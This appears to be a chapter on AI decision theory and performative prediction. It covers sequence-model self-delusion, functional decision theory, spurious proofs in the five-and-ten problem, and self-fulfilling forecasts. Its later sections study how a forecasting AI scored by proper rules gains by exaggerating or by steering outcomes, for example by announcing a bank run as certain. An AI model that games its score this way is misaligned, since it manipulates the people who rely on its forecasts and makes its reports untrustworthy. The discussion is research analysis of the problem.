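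A program that learns only to predict what comes next in a sequence may fail to make this distinction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, studies this problem in sequence models, the kind of program behind chatbots. People can also use these models to choose actions by having them predict what an expert would do next.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

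The model then has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. That choice goes into its record of events, where it looks exactly like a choice by the expert. In the training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the right probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

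The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. The choice then does not change the probabilities of the two arrangements, and back-door adjustment gives the probability of a prize as 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Conditioning would be right if somebody filled the boxes after the choice, to match it. The model therefore needs information about the order of causes as well as the data.

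They also tried a longer game with five slot machines, known as a bandit problem. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model has to imitate the expert over 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best.

An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's can get stuck. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should count against machine 3, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But the expert picks the best machine six times as often as any other given machine. The imitator therefore multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6 for the choice and divides them by 3 for the loss. The odds double, so it is more confident in machine 3 after losing than it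 was before trying it.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each imitator. The imitator that conditioned on its own choices mostly played a bad machine in two of its runs. The one that treated its choices as interventions tried several machines in every run and ended up mostly playing the best. Six runs are only an illustration, but they fit the arithmetic.

Engineers who design control systems usually avoid treating a system's own actions as evidence about the world, without having to think about it. Pearl notes in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that decision theorists traditionally used actions as labels for choosing among probability distributions, not as events with probabilities of their own. A sequence model doesn't make this separation, because it receives its own words and everyone else's as the same kind of data. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that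 says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but when asked again it gives the same answer, because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

They proposed training the model with two kinds of feedback, which they call factual and counterfactual teaching. Factual teaching is for observations, such as what is in a box. The model predicts the observation and is penalized more the less probability it gave to what happened. Counterfactual teaching is for actions. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes an action of its own, and the game continues from there. The expert, who can see the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action, whichever action the model took. They proved that a flexible enough model, trained to convergence this way,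 treats its own past actions as interventions.

The method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings of past experts are not enough. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with box 2 may come from a game where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. They also pointed out that the delusion matters little when observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

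The survey *Causal Machine Learning (2022)* adopted their explanation, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models (2024)* tested a remedy. In its padlock game, a player sets 15 switches to match a code. The first ten settings are always the same, but the last five change at random, so even a perfect player may have to try many of their 32 combinations. A model that treats its first guess as if it came from someone who knew the code has little reason to keep trying. Further training on the model's own play reduced these delusions.

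This result may seem to conflict with Ortega and colleagues' warning that a language model retrained on its own text would only become surer of its mistakes, but the difference is probably due to the data. In the padlock game, the lock shows whether each guess worked, so a record of bad guesses shows that the player's choices are no guide to the code. Web pages may contain a chatbot's false statement about a menu without any sign that a chatbot wrote it or that it is false.

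A water system could make the same mistake when it interprets the officials' choices. Suppose it prints "flush" without any sign of contamination, and the officials obey. If the system then reads the flush in its log and interprets it using the old records, it will raise the probability of contamination from 20 to 69 percent, although nobody has tested the water. To avoid this, the log should record what the system advised before each decision and what the officials knew on their own. Testing the water after each flush would also show whether flushing was still a sign of contamination.

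## What if the question is about the system's own computation?

In the water example, the system's report was one printout, read by one group of officials. But the same program can run in many places at once, and then "this computation outputs a" has two meanings. In the physical version of the output reading, one machine displays a, and everything that does not depend on that display stays the same. In the logical version, the function the machine computes has the value a, so every machine that computes the same function on the same data also displays a.

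### A bridge and a thousand phones

Suppose 1,000 commuters have phones that run the same route program on the same traffic data, and they all follow its advice. They can cross a bridge, which takes 10 + 0.03n minutes when n of them use it, or take the motorway, which takes 25 minutes however many use it.

Let F be the value of the function, and let R₁ to R₁₀₀₀ be what the phones display. The causal graph has an arrow from F to each display:

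F → R₁, F → R₂, …, F → R₁₀₀₀

The physical version is do(R₁ = bridge). It erases the arrow from F to R₁ and leaves the other 999 phones alone. The logical version is do(F = bridge), which keeps all the arrows. If the phones would otherwise display "motorway", the forecasts are:

- do(R₁ = bridge): 10 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 10 minutes
- do(F = bridge): 10 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 40 minutes
- do(F = motorway): 25 minutes

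A program that chooses its advice by the physical forecast will display "bridge", because the forecast is 10 minutes for the bridge and 25 for the motorway. Every other phone does the same calculation, so everyone spends 40 minutes on the bridge. If the program instead assumes that the other 999 drivers are on the bridge, switching one phone to "motorway" cuts that driver's trip from 40 minutes to 25. The program then displays "motorway" on every phone, leaving the bridge empty. Whatever the program assumes about the other phones, its own output makes the assumption false.

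The logical version compares 40 minutes with 25 and favours the motorway. That result depends on how many phones run the program. The two routes take equally long at n = 500, so if fewer than 500 phones ran it and everyone else stayed on the motorway, the logical version would favour the bridge.

Neither piece of advice is ideal if everyone gets it. The average trip is shortest when 250 drivers take the bridge. They cross in 17.5 minutes, the rest take 25, and the average is about 23.1. The program could use the phones' serial numbers to send a quarter of the drivers to the bridge. This requires evaluating a policy, which is a rule that gives an output for each possible input.

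### Theories that intervene on the function

By 2012, LessWrong writers had been discussing the logical version for about three years. The commenter's phrase "this computation outputs $action" resembles a formula that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). The formula weighs outcomes by their probability if "this computation yields A". Yudkowsky called the approach timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized it by saying that agents should choose as though they controlled the output of the abstract computation they carry out, including everywhere else that computation runs.

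Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became updateless decision theory. Dai considered a program S that must choose an output for input X, and asked what would follow if it returned Y instead of Z. Any larger program that calls S would receive Y, and so would any program that calls S′, a differently written program that always gives the same output as S. To work out less obvious consequences, Dai assumed that S had a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but did not specify how it would work. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent following Dai's theory also chooses a whole policy before taking account of what it has observed.

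Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the idea into one formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, and V for the utility of the result. E means the expected value, and argmax_a picks the action a for which that value is highest. G is a graph like the one for the phones, with arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the formula picks. Inside the do( ), it is a variable in the graph that stands for the formula's own result, like F in the route example. The causal formula intervenes on the physical act instead, as with R₁:

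CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work out 6288 + 1048 correctly, they must agree, although neither affects the other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has in effect calculated the player's decision, so functional decision theory recommends taking one box. The gene in the smoking example does no such calculation, so the theory recommends smoking.

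### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

If the route function returns "motorway" on this morning's data, supposing that it returns "bridge" on the same data is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. This is a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a fixed computation returns a value other than its actual one.

The usual methods don't handle the supposition that a computation returned something other than what it does return. A system that knows its output assigns probability zero to any other, so conditioning on a different output means dividing zero by zero. Lewis's method uses the most similar possible world where the supposition is true, but there is no possible world where the same computation gives a different result. Deduction gives too many answers, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If a function provably doesn't return "bridge", we can prove that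 "if the function returned 'bridge', the trip would take 40 minutes", and we can prove the same sentence with 3 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operator that would update an agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical sentence were true, but they did not know how to define it. Their formula doesn't need one because it takes the graph G as given. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical arrows. Experiments like moving a barometer's needle have no counterpart here, because no experimenter can change the total of 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

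The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, adds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the revised beliefs may not be coherent probabilities, because the agent presumably stays certain of the basic rules of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. He also asks whether the supposition extends to similar inputs. If the route function had returned "bridge" on the 8:00 data, would it also have returned "bridge" on the slightly different 8:05 data? If so, the advice at 8:00 might depend on the traffic at 8:05.

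Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. This reply is fair while the result of the calculation is unknown, but it helps less when a system can prove what its own output will be.

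### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the trouble with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Two short programs describe the situation. The universe program, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent program, A, has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

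"If A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y."

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though it looks as if it should end up with $10. This happens because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs coded as numbers. If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P, as Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

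Let P be the sentence "If A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0." The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it. Since x is 5 and y is 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence counts as true when its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
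5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the source code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conclusion.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The reasoning is circular but logically correct, so the agent can't discover a mistake by thinking longer.

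They also consider an agent that starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first one that gives a value for each bill. It takes the $10 here, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the universe program is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer, while a spurious one can stay short.

### An oracle asked about an answer it will not give

The same thing can happen to a program that only gives advice. Suppose the route program has a single subscriber, who always follows its advice. The bridge takes 10 minutes and the motorway 25. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if this program prints 'motorway', the trip takes x minutes, and if it prints 'bridge', the trip takes y minutes", where x and y can be 10, 25 or 60. If it finds a proof of one in which the motorway is faster, it prints "motorway". Otherwise it prints "bridge".

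The seven steps still hold if x is 25 and y is 60. The program then prints "motorway", with a forecast of 60 minutes for the bridge. Even if other people cross the bridge in 10 minutes every day, that doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast is about what happens when the program prints "bridge", which it never does.

An oracle can also go wrong without Löb's theorem if someone asks it about an output it can rule out. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low", in a setting where "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. A system that evaluates options by looking for proofs may conclude that "Medium" is the program's best option, because it can prove "if the program returns 'Medium', it earns 3". It could prove the same statement with any other number in place of 3, since the program never returns "Medium".

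This difficulty arises only in the logical version. In the implementation reading and the physical version, we suppose ordinary events. The first is that a person drives across the bridge, and the second is that one screen displays "bridge", which a fault could cause.

### Proposed repairs

One response is to design the search so that spurious proofs do no harm. Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of updateless decision theory in which the procedure ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. If it could prove that it will not adopt a policy, it could then prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. Unless it had already found another policy with that outcome, it would adopt this one, contradicting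 the first proof. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used this argument in 2014 to show that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

The guarantee covers the chosen policy but not the forecasts for the others. If the program can immediately prove that "bridge" gives the best outcome, and stops there, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does not print "motorway", which makes every forecast for "motorway" provable. This would matter to users of Karnofsky's tool, because he wanted it to display the alternatives along with the winner. The procedure also has to determine whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, and it cannot handle outcomes that depend on chance.

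Proof-based reasoning works better for some questions about other programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. Levine reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, using the proof language Lean. Levine also lists an open problem about programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, which is how long the search must be for such an argument to work. A designer who hoped to avoid spurious proofs by keeping the search short would need a similar figure.

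Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. Blocking Löb's theorem would stop the seven-step argument, but a system that can calculate its own answer would still need a way to reason about the answers it won't give.

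Perhaps the system should never be certain of its answer. Logical induction, which Levine describes, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each statement as a stock whose price is its probability, while a slow process of deduction reveals which statements are true. It must set prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. A route program could then give "this program prints 'bridge'" a probability of, say, 0.3 while still working out its answer, and condition on that statement without dividing by zero.

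The resulting forecast may not be sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that nearly always takes $1 when it could have $100. It takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs its decision, and then it needs a $1,000 check-up. When the agent conditions on taking the $100, it expects to lose $900 overall, so it keeps taking the $1. Similarly, if a phone displays "bridge" only when its memory is faulty, the forecast for "bridge" describes drivers with faulty phones. This is the inference reading, with the program's output as the evidence.

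Forcing the system to try every output now and then gives it real data, but the results depend on whether its copies experiment separately or together. Suppose each phone independently displays "bridge" on 1 percent of mornings. About ten drivers then use the bridge each day, and they cross in 10.3 minutes. A program that learns from these records will send all 1,000 drivers there. If all the phones experimented on the same mornings, the recorded crossing time would be 40 minutes, because all 1,000 drivers would be on the bridge. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who is good at predicting people might not foresee one random theft, but would notice a general willingness to steal.

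### Supplying the answer from outside

The five-and-ten problem is easy from outside the agent. Anyone who reads the universe program can see where the agent's output goes, put in a 5 or a 10, and read off the result. The company behind the route program could likewise use a traffic simulation that takes the advice as an input. Engineers would enter "bridge" and get 40 minutes, then enter "motorway" and get 25. They wouldn't have to suppose that the route program's calculation comes out differently, because the simulation never runs that program.

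In 2023, Rubi and Johannes, two researchers in the SERI MATS training programme, made a related proposal for forecasts that depend on other forecasts by the same system. They suggested that an oracle could predict what would happen if a simpler oracle, or a fixed set of probabilities over possible outputs, replaced its own predictions. The forecast then doesn't depend on itself. They left open which replacement to use.

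Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever leaves the blank has already solved most of the problem by deciding which parts of the world count as the agent. The traffic simulation needs 1,000 blanks with the same entry, which the company knows because it installed the program. Suppose instead that 400 phones run the original program and 600 run a rewritten version that always gives the same answers. If the engineers count only the original and leave the other 600 drivers on the motorway, their forecast for the bridge is 10 + 0.03 × 400 = 22 minutes, and the bridge looks better. If they count both versions, the forecast is 40 minutes. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a system could recognise such a copy in a foreign programming language, or deal with a program that matches its answers only 80 percent of the time.

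The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute the same thing if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different things if it means what it means here. MacAskill concludes that the answer depends on how people interpret the machines' symbols. He calls functional decision theory a "promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals.

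Demski replied in the comments that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because "functional decision theory" was meant to name a family of theories. He added that evidential decision theory also has serious problems when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. The division by zero shows that he is right about that, but it doesn't supply the missing account. The calculator example matters less for the phones, because the same drivers read the same words on every screen. It becomes more important when the system has to decide which strangers' programs, or which people's habits of thought, count as copies of its own.

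Schwarz suggests supposing that one is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which involves no false mathematics. For the route program, this could mean supposing that the company had shipped different code. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea and object that a predictor has calculated the output of the agent's actual decision procedure, so the supposition must change the prediction too.

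Suppose the highway authority runs the route program the night before, on the data the program will use in the morning. It learns that the program will output "motorway", and closes half of the bridge for repairs. If the company changed the code in the morning, the closure would still be in place. Shipping different code a week earlier would have changed what the authority found, and supposing that this happened involves nothing impossible. But if the authority had written its own program that gives the same answers, even the earlier change would not affect what it found, because changing the company's code would not change the authority's.

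The closure also shows how the logical version can conflict with what people can see. A driver at the bridge sees that half of it is closed, but the logical forecast for "bridge" describes a morning when the authority expected that advice and left the bridge fully open. MacAskill makes this objection with a case called Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill them, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted that they would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because, if the person's decision procedure had that output, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

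Demski defends the recommendation by considering every outcome that was possible before the prediction. Someone who always takes the left box almost never encounters a bomb, while someone who always takes the right box pays $100 every time. MacAskill grants that it can be good to be a certain sort of person, but he judges the act separately, and taking the left box when it holds the bomb means burning to death. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps the recommendations of such theories but presents them as cooperation with one's past self.

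For the route program, the choice between these views depends on who is asking. A company deciding which code to ship should consider how the authority will respond to the code. A driver who has reached the barriers needs a forecast for the half-closed bridge.

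## What if announcing the prediction changes the outcome?

A system can affect the world without recommending anything. Suppose a theatre is raising money for a new roof, and a forecasting system publishes the probability that the campaign will reach its goal. People are more willing to give to a campaign that looks likely to succeed, so a higher forecast leads to more donations.

A reaction function, written f, takes the probability the system announces and returns the probability of the event after the announcement. This is the output reading applied to a numerical output, so f(p) = P(Y | do(R = p)), where Y is the event and R is the report. For the theatre, suppose f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The campaign then has a 36 percent chance of succeeding if the system announces 0 and a 76 percent chance if it announces 1.

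Suppose also that the chance would be 50 percent if nobody published a forecast. If the system announces 0.50, the chance becomes 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, and the forecast is wrong because the system announced it. A self-consistent prediction is still right after the system announces it, so f(p) = p. For the theatre, p = 0.36 + 0.4p gives 0.6p = 0.36, so the self-consistent prediction is 0.60.

### When a self-consistent prediction exists

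In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If the forecaster corrects for people's reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered this argument for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered it for election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both answers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and assume that the predicted quantity stays within limits and that a small change in the forecast doesn't make the outcome jump.

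The argument for a single probability has three steps. Let d(p) = f(p) − p be the gap between the true chance and the announced one.

1. f(0) is a probability, so it is at least 0, and d(0) is zero or positive.
2. f(1) is at most 1, so d(1) is zero or negative.
3. If f has no jumps, d has none either. It can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero, and wherever it is zero, f(p) = p.

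Brouwer's theorem extends this to several numbers at once, such as the chances of five candidates in an election.

The theorem does not imply that a forecaster will reach the right number by repeated correction. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when they expect a jam, so that announcing a chance p of a jam makes the actual chance f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 finds that the chance is 0.7, announces 0.7, finds that it is 0.3, and alternates between the two forever. The self-consistent prediction is 0.5, but the forecaster has to know f to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so forecasters may never discover the right prediction even if there is one.

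Sometimes no prediction remains correct after it is announced. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and a student has a 70 percent chance of graduating with help and a 30 percent chance without it. Any forecast below 50 percent makes the chance 70 percent, and any other forecast makes it 30 percent, so no forecast is correct once the counsellors have read it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that correct public predictions can also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

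There can also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are self-consistent. If the newspaper announces a 10 percent chance, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10 percent. If it announces 90 percent, they rush to withdraw and the chance is 90 percent.

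Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. They make f slope downwards, so f(p) = p can have only one solution. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. They make f slope upwards, so the equation can have many solutions.

### Why a good score can require a wrong forecast

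A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest in expectation for the true probability, provided the forecast does not affect the event. A common one penalises squared error: the forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest for a fifty-fifty event and zero for a certain one. When the forecast doesn't influence the event, the forecaster can't change the second term, so the best policy is to announce q, which makes the first term zero.

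For the theatre, q depends on the announcement, so the forecaster can reduce the second term too:

| Announced | True chance | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing 0.80, which is 12 percentage points above the resulting chance of 0.68. Substituting q = 0.36 + 0.4p into the formula gives an expected loss of 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36, which is lowest at p = 0.80, where its slope, 0.4p − 0.32, is zero. The forecaster exaggerates because a higher forecast brings in donations, and a campaign with a 68 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 60 percent chance.

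The same calculation works for any smooth f. The expected loss can be written as p² − 2p f(p) + f(p), and setting its slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the chance moves per unit of forecast. For the theatre, the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, it can be honest only if it equals one half or if a small change in it has no effect on the event.

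Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule (one where only the true probability gets the best expected score) and every prediction strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that makes that prediction the only self-consistent one, yet another forecast scores better. This is true even if the reaction function has to dampen the forecast's influence, as the theatre's does. They also showed that such cases are typical. Under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is picked at random, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

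### How large the error can be

Under squared-error scoring, the formula above implies that the error is at most half the steepest slope of f, because p differs from ½ by at most ½. If changing the forecast barely changes the event's probability, the best-scoring forecast is therefore close to the probability that results from announcing it.

With two outcomes, a designer can reduce the error further by choosing a different scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of someone who truthfully reports p. The error is at most the slope of f times |G′(p)| / G″(p), the steepness of G divided by its curvature. If G is proportional to e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, and the designer can make it as small as they like by increasing K. In the theatre example, K = 40 gives a maximum error of 0.4 / 40 = 0.01. The best-scoring forecast is then about 0.617, and the true chance is about 0.607.

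The drawback is that the rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. With K = 40, it penalizes a small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. An AI trained with such a rule might learn to predict well in one range and badly in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

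With three or more outcomes, however, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given limit on its influence. When the influence is small, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to it. Many forecasts that matter have three or more possible outcomes, such as those for an election with three candidates.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes and computed the best report for each under squared-error scoring. The computation finished in 948 cases. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true sets of probabilities, averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. The report's distance from the self-consistent prediction averaged 0.15. These figures depend on how the researchers drew the functions, which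 gave forecasts a lot of influence over the outcome. A single real forecast would usually have less, although a system that millions of people consult might not.

All these results assume a forecaster who knows f and picks the report with the best expected score.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers have also studied this problem. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, and they distinguish two standards for a model that makes such predictions.

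A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is scored on the data that result from its own use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that result from using the stable model. When the prediction is a single probability scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-consistent ones.

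Their smallest example is a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the model's own forecast. The model announces a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and the actual chance is then ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The theatre example is the same as this coin with X = 1, μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4. The stable value is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, which gives a forecast of 0.60. The optimal value is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, which gives a forecast of 0.80.

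Companies usually deal with such effects by retraining: they use a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model and repeat. In the theatre example, each new forecast is the chance that resulted from announcing the previous one. Starting from 0.80, the forecasts are 0.68, 0.632, 0.613 and so on, and their distance from 0.60 shrinks to 40 percent of its size each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the model's influence is small enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

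Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a prediction strongly influences the outcome. In one example, a video platform shows a video more prominently if it predicts people will watch it for longer. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 6 minutes of watching, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. A platform that first predicts 6 minutes will then predict 15, then 28.5, and so on without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a suitable penalty, the prediction for this video settles at 2.4 minutes, although people then watch for 9.6.

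The predictions would still rank videos by quality, which may be all the platform needs, but as forecasts of watch time they are too low by a factor of four. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for oracles because they reward wrong answers even when the answers affect nothing. Hardt's method can also help find the self-consistent prediction, if there is one. If the predictions' influence on the outcome follows his formula and does not change over time, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out how strong that influence is. One can then calculate the self-consistent prediction directly.

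Perdomo showed in 2025 that a system can find valid predictions efficiently even if the reaction function jumps. The method adjusts its forecasts as outcomes come in. For each possible new forecast, one version adds up its past errors on similar forecasts. It then announces a number at which overestimates and underestimates cancel, or 0 or 1 if there is no such number. After many rounds, the final system picks one of its past forecasting rules at random each time it answers.

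Randomising gets around the missing solution in the school example. Suppose the system announces 0.499 half the time and 0.500 the other half. The average forecast is about 0.5. Half of the students get help, and on average half of all the students graduate. The forecasts therefore pass any test that treats 0.499 and 0.500 as nearly the same. But anyone who knows the threshold can see that students with a forecast of 0.499 have a 70 percent chance of graduating and those with 0.500 have a 30 percent chance. The forecasts are valid in Perdomo's sense, but no individual student should rely on them.

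Perdomo also showed that valid forecasts can have the worst possible loss. In his example, the event's true chance is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower when it is more than 0.5. Valid forecasts stay close to 0.5, where the expected squared error is about 0.25. If the system announces 0, the event has a 0.01 chance of happening, and the expected loss is also 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them.

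Writers on AI safety see steering as the danger. In Perdomo's example, announcing 1 also has a loss of 0.01, so a system judged only by this loss would score equally well whether it made the event nearly impossible or nearly certain. If the event were a bank run, the difference would matter a great deal to people.

### Choosing between valid predictions

In the bank example, squared-error scoring leads to a bad result, because the newspaper's AI minimises its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run then becomes f(1) = 0.946, and the expected loss is only 0.054. Announcing 0.1 is honest and would leave the bank fairly safe, but the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, imposes an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, but its best forecast here is still high, at about 0.97.

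Requiring self-consistency would rule out both of these forecasts and leave 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A system that always announced 0.9 in such cases would appear well calibrated, because about nine in ten of those banks would suffer a run, but it would have caused most of those runs. Comparing its forecasts with events can't reveal this, because we don't see what would have happened after a different announcement.

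Choosing among valid predictions is therefore a form of influence. The question "how likely is a run?" has three correct answers, so something other than the question must determine which one the system gives. A system that has learned a preference, such as one for events that are easy to predict, can act on it without ever giving an inaccurate answer. Proper scoring rules can create such a preference by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, with two outcomes, the best-scoring self-consistent prediction is always either the highest or the lowest.

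A system that chose the prediction with the best consequences would be acting as an agent, because it would need information about what people want and would use its answers to bring that about. Most people would want the newspaper to announce 0.1, but in other cases they may disagree about which outcome is best. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could use an honest oracle only where there is a single self-consistent prediction and its consequences are acceptable, though someone would first have to establish that both conditions hold.

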